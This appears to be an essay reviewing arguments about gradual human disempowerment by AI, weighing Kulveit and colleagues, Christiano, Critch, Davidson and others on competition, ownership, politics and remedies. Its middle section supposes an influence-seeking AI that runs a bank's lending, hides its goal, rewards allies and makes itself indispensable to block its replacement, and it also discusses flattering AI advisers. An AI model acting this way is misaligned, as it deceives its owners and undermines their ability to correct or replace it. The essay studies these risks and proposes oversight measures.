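Some measures of the American labour share have fallen since about 2000. Most of that fall was not the start of this process, because it came before firms widely used modern AI, so AI cannot have caused it.

A further fall in workers' share of income would not by itself show that AI was replacing them, because the share can also fall when a few firms dominate their markets or when workers lose bargaining power for other reasons. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast, though other improvements can raise it too.

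Neither the labour share nor consumer spending measures who makes economic decisions. If an AI agent chooses someone's shoes, the purchase still counts as consumer spending. If an AI system runs a warehouse and people carry out its instructions, their wages still count as labour income. Both figures could therefore stay unchanged while AI systems gained effective control. Conversely, the labour share could fall to zero while people kept control as owners.

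### Drift that nobody intends

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has two well-known forerunners. One is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half is about goals that are easy to measure over short periods, which machine learning can pursue by trial and error. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system that learns only from the number of reports may do either. People can respond for a while by improving the measure or banning the worst tricks. Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for them eventually, so they will hand it to automated systems that have measurable goals of their own.

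Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) emphasizes competition more. In Critch's main story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers gradually let it run their staff. The most automated companies close deals fastest and trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, people rely on the companies' factories for too many basic needs to shut them down. Production then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

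Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, which move to countries with looser rules. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition drives the process regardless of who takes each step, so if one company were shut down, another would take its place.

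The argument is least convincing on how companies that began by earning money for shareholders come to produce for production's sake. Critch says little about this, but boards could cause it themselves by reviewing their AI chief executives' plans less often. Suppose every board reviews these plans weekly until a few switch to monthly reviews and their firms win more contracts. The other boards follow, and later they all move to yearly reviews, though all of them would have preferred to keep the weekly ones. Every AI executive has followed its instructions, but it now makes thousands of decisions between reviews, based on an old and incomplete account of what the shareholders want.

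*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why such steps are hard to reverse. AI systems start with emails and paperwork, then run projects, departments and whole supply chains. Each step is a small, apparently sensible decision that saves time or money. Once AI systems set the pace of work, a company needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes more expensive.

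Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to our reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people can still control a grid that they cannot safely shut off. Texas officials changed the price of electricity while the grid kept running, because ERCOT's staff knew which number to change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* also notes that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Society may therefore be safe enough even if it cannot live without AI, as long as people can still correct or replace the systems one at a time.

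### An AI that seeks influence

The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that try to gain influence. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that sought influence would also try to score well, because developers would then give it more to do. Testing such a system for honesty might only teach it to appear honest. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, since early attempts to gain influence might be too clumsy to succeed.

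At first, such a system would gain influence mostly by being useful. Suppose a regional bank lets an AI system approve business loans, and the system has a purpose of its own that more influence would serve. It could use its position in several ways:

- **Resources:** It favours borrowers that will spend the money on data centres and on services that run on the same AI model.
- **Allies:** It lends generously to the largest local employers, which would then have reason to oppose its replacement.
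- **Indispensability:** It writes thousands of custom loan contracts that only it can administer cheaply.

Each decision could have a reasonable business explanation. If the bank later wanted a different system, its borrowers, its own staff and perhaps the mayor would object. This system would protect its position by rewarding its supporters, which people are less likely to complain about than ruining opponents, as Asimov's Machines did. One agent in Andon Labs' test markets did make itself its rivals' wholesaler, but it did so to make a profit, as it had been told to.

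Christiano thinks influence-seeking systems might eventually stop cooperating during a war, a disaster or a cyberattack, when people could not recover from many automated systems failing together. People could also lose control without any visible catastrophe, and leaders might find one day that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control" over their institutions.

The two routes to losing control need different conditions.

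| | Unintended drift | Deliberate pursuit of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals | Slightly wrong or outdated goals may be enough | A lasting goal that more influence would serve |
| Deception | Not needed | The system must hide its goal from developers and owners |
| Competition | Strong enough to punish firms that keep oversight | Helpful but not essential |
| Starting point | Many firms across the economy | One system in an important position |
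| Best chance of stopping it | Competitors agree to keep oversight | Someone exposes the system and its developer withdraws every copy |

A gradual loss of human oversight would also help an AI system that was seeking influence. If a bank had stopped reviewing the system's loan decisions in order to keep up with its rivals, it would be unlikely to notice that the system was favouring its own allies.

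### Myerson: fewer people managing more

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Roger Myerson (2026) is more worried about power passing to a small number of people. He divides workers into caretakers, who had to go out to work during the covid-19 pandemic, and networkers, who could work from home. Networkers take in digital information, apply what they know and send out more digital information. AI can learn to do the same if it has enough examples of experts' work, so in principle it could replace anyone whose job can move online.

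Many networkers help large organisations decide how to allocate resources. In Myerson's account, motors replaced human muscle while electric communication made human brains more useful, and the number of networking jobs grew enormously in the 20th century. The educated middle class that filled these jobs may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this by making administration cheap, which would let larger organisations run with fewer people in charge.

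This is similar to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that AI will favour central ownership, but Myerson is more concerned with what happens to politics when the people in the middle disappear. Those people are also a check on their superiors. A director who wants thousands of claims wrongly refused needs many managers to cooperate, and some may object or tell a journalist.

Whether the remaining managers gain or lose power depends on how much of the AI's work they can check. Suppose 2,000 managers at an insurer decide 5 million claims a year. Each decides about 10 per working day, or one every 48 minutes. If AI takes over the claims and 20 managers remain, each is responsible for about 1,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds. If they can write rules that the AI reliably follows and test a sample of its decisions, they are far more powerful than the 2,000 were. If they cannot, they have effective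 control over very little of the company, even though they have formal authority over all of it.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AI with human-level general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, organisations will keep needing people who can question an instruction, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument fails at an early step. But AI could weaken this check without replacing every official, as the example of the insurer with 20 remaining managers shows.

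### People would still own the capital

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism of the economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people may stop earning wages but sees little reason to expect AI systems to own anything. If nobody pays AI systems, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between ever more copies may drive those wages down to the cost of running the copies. If wages stay high, governments can tax away more than half of them. He also doubts that competition would force people to give property to AI, since an owner can tell her AI to make as much money as possible and never check on it.

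Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. This is good evidence that owners can suffer relative disempowerment. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich. Owners today can buy shares in new industries, and Davidson expects AI to invest for them.

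A better reply is that ownership gives only formal authority. The owner who never checks in does not decide what her money builds, and she knows only what her AI tells her about the results. Christiano imagines shareholders who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded.

How much an owner loses depends on how misaligned her AI is. Suppose investments grow by 10% a year, but her AI reduces her return to 9% by serving its own purposes. After 50 years she has 37% less than she would with an aligned AI, but still 74 times what she started with. If the AI reduces her return to 5%, she has 90% less. Small misalignment therefore leaves owners with most of their wealth, which supports Davidson, but moderate misalignment over a long period would take most of it away.

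His objection also applies only to people who own capital. He agrees that they would be a small fraction of humanity and that economic power would become much more concentrated.

### Voters could tax and regulate

People without capital would have to rely on politics. An AI economy could become so large that a small share of it might keep everyone comfortable, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people would still need land, food and energy, and that an AI able to outbid them for these would leave them with less. It also argues that legal protection is enough only while the AI's dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need.

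Suppose people need 5% of all resources. If AI systems took that 5%, they would lose 4% from the loss of human work and 3% from the conflict. The total loss of 7% exceeds the gain, so they do better by respecting the law. If human work becomes worth only 1%, the total loss falls to 4% and taking the 5% becomes profitable. The argument assumes that AI systems bargain for themselves. Under it, laws would still protect people if they remained binding after people had lost their leverage. Developers could try to achieve this by training AI systems to value obeying the law, but they would first have to solve much of the alignment problem.

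Human governments might also lose interest in protecting people. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty is false for the first two. Saudi Arabia has often treated its citizens generously without letting them elect a national parliament, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

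Norway was already a democracy with broad taxation when it found oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that timing matters. This is a good argument for deciding how to tax and share AI income while governments still need workers' taxes and votes. But AI might replace citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, which Norway's oil industry never did.

### AI advisers would warn people

Davidson expects people who have solved alignment to have truthful, superhumanly capable assistants that would warn them if they were heading for catastrophe. The economist Lionel Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that ordinary citizens could benefit too, by using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. This would strengthen human control, because voters seldom have the time or expertise to do it themselves.

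However, people may not choose truthful advisers. When Davidson tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines companies selling AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, because customers prefer it. A minority pays for honest AI, but everyone else says the honest AI is no more truthful than their own. The flattering AI is still accurate about anything users can easily check, so they have little reason to doubt it.

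A warning also does not give anyone the power to act on it. If an AI executive warns a company's board that yearly reviews are too rare, the board may agree and still refuse to bring back weekly reviews while its competitors manage without them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome even if every AI is aligned with its user, because people will keep voluntarily giving AI more power.

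Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to let well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. This seems right for decisions whose results people can judge for themselves, such as whether the trains run on time. It is less convincing for decisions about what society should aim for, because a mistake could go unnoticed for decades and the AI would influence how people judged the results.

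### People would notice and resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people also react to what they expect. Depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of what AI might do could similarly cause major social conflict before the technology is powerful enough to do it, and that conflict could slow, reverse or redirect its adoption.

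Davidson is right that the argument needs to include resistance. Soviet ministries blocked a national computer network that threatened their power, and American prosecutors sued RealPage. He adds that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem, and that they would all have a strong incentive to solve it if everyone were losing.

But workers may be least likely to resist when resistance would be most effective. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would therefore have the least reason to strike while employers still need them, and by the time their wages collapse, employers could carry on without them.

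Christiano also doubts that people would ever agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while. Reformers might see a problem but not know what to change, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Fixing every small failure promptly could also make the danger harder to see, because people may never experience a medium-sized failure that persuades them to do more.

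### The danger is a human elite

Davidson thinks power is far more likely to become concentrated in a few people than to be lost by all humans. He asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose control if their AI were aligned. He grants that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out, on top of other risks from AI. Neither estimate is based on data, so they mainly show how much informed people disagree.

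Davidson argues, in part, that so few leaders could reach an agreement because they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish cheating. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year while both keep human review of their AI. A company that drops the review earns 14 for one year, until the other does the same, and then both earn 6. If a company values next year's income at more than half of this year's, it does better by keeping the review. But if the first to drop it gains a permanent lead and earns 14 every year, a company does better by dropping it however much it values future income, and the agreement fails. Davidson's argument therefore depends on early leads being temporary, and they may not be if AI speeds up the development of better AI.

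It also depends on the number of competitors. His strongest case for gradual disempowerment involves about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting the models. An agreement among so many would be much harder to enforce. Small groups can agree more easily, but they create the concentration of power he fears.

Most people lose influence whether or not an elite keeps control, but what they can do about it differs. An elite with effective control could change course, and other people could bargain with it, sue it or overthrow it. If the elite had lost control too, replacing its members would change little.

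### Measuring, limiting and redistributing

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest ways to measure it, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.

Unsupervised spending is the most practical of these, because banks could record whether a person had approved each payment. The share of decisions made by AI would be much harder to measure. For example, it was impossible to tell from RealPage's acceptance rates whether managers agreed with the software or gave in to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, says that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If a team's work no longer reflected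 its human members' values but was still better than the work of people alone, important decisions could become misaligned while still being attributed to a person.

None of these figures would measure whether people could take back control. Regulators could test that by having a bank or a port run for a day without its main AI system, or with a competitor's, and recording the cost. If the cost rose every year, people would be losing the ability to overrule the system, even if they rarely wanted to.

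Limits on what AI may own would make it harder for a system to build up wealth in its own name, but they would not affect an AI that manages wealth for inattentive owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations through which AI agents would act, argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case and that most protection against disempowerment has to be political. A limit on how much any AI system can spend or lend without human approval would cover both the wealth it owns and the wealth it manages. Firms would have an incentive to split payments to stay under the limit, so it would have to apply to a system's total spending and lending. The people giving approval would also have to examine what they approve.

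Redistribution could prevent poverty but might leave people no more powerful. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* observes that when a central authority provides everything, people have less reason to understand how things work or to use whatever power they have. A government can also easily cut a monthly payment. Giving every citizen voting shares would be somewhat safer, because the government would have to confiscate property to take them back. The votes would still need to influence what companies do, and most small shareholders today do not vote.

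Myerson would tax AI to subsidise education. He argues that firms have another reason to invest in AI rather than people, because employees with new skills can demand higher wages. Subsidies might matter most in places that lose so many jobs that children grow up without seeing adults at work. Such a tax would help preserve the skills people need to check AI systems, but it could not ensure that people earned money from those skills if AI did the same work for almost nothing.

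All these measures cost something, so a country that adopts them alone may lose business to one that does not. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer. For example, a rule requiring every large bank to have people review a sample of its loans would cost each bank money without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others. Banks in countries without the rule would still have an advantage, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider international coordination essential.

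Davidson would leave most of this work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. Waiting is sensible for detailed rules about systems that do not exist yet, but riskier for taxes that need workers' political support or for skills that take years to rebuild. For example, a bank can cheaply keep a few experienced loan officers today. If it waits twenty years, there may be nobody left to train new ones.
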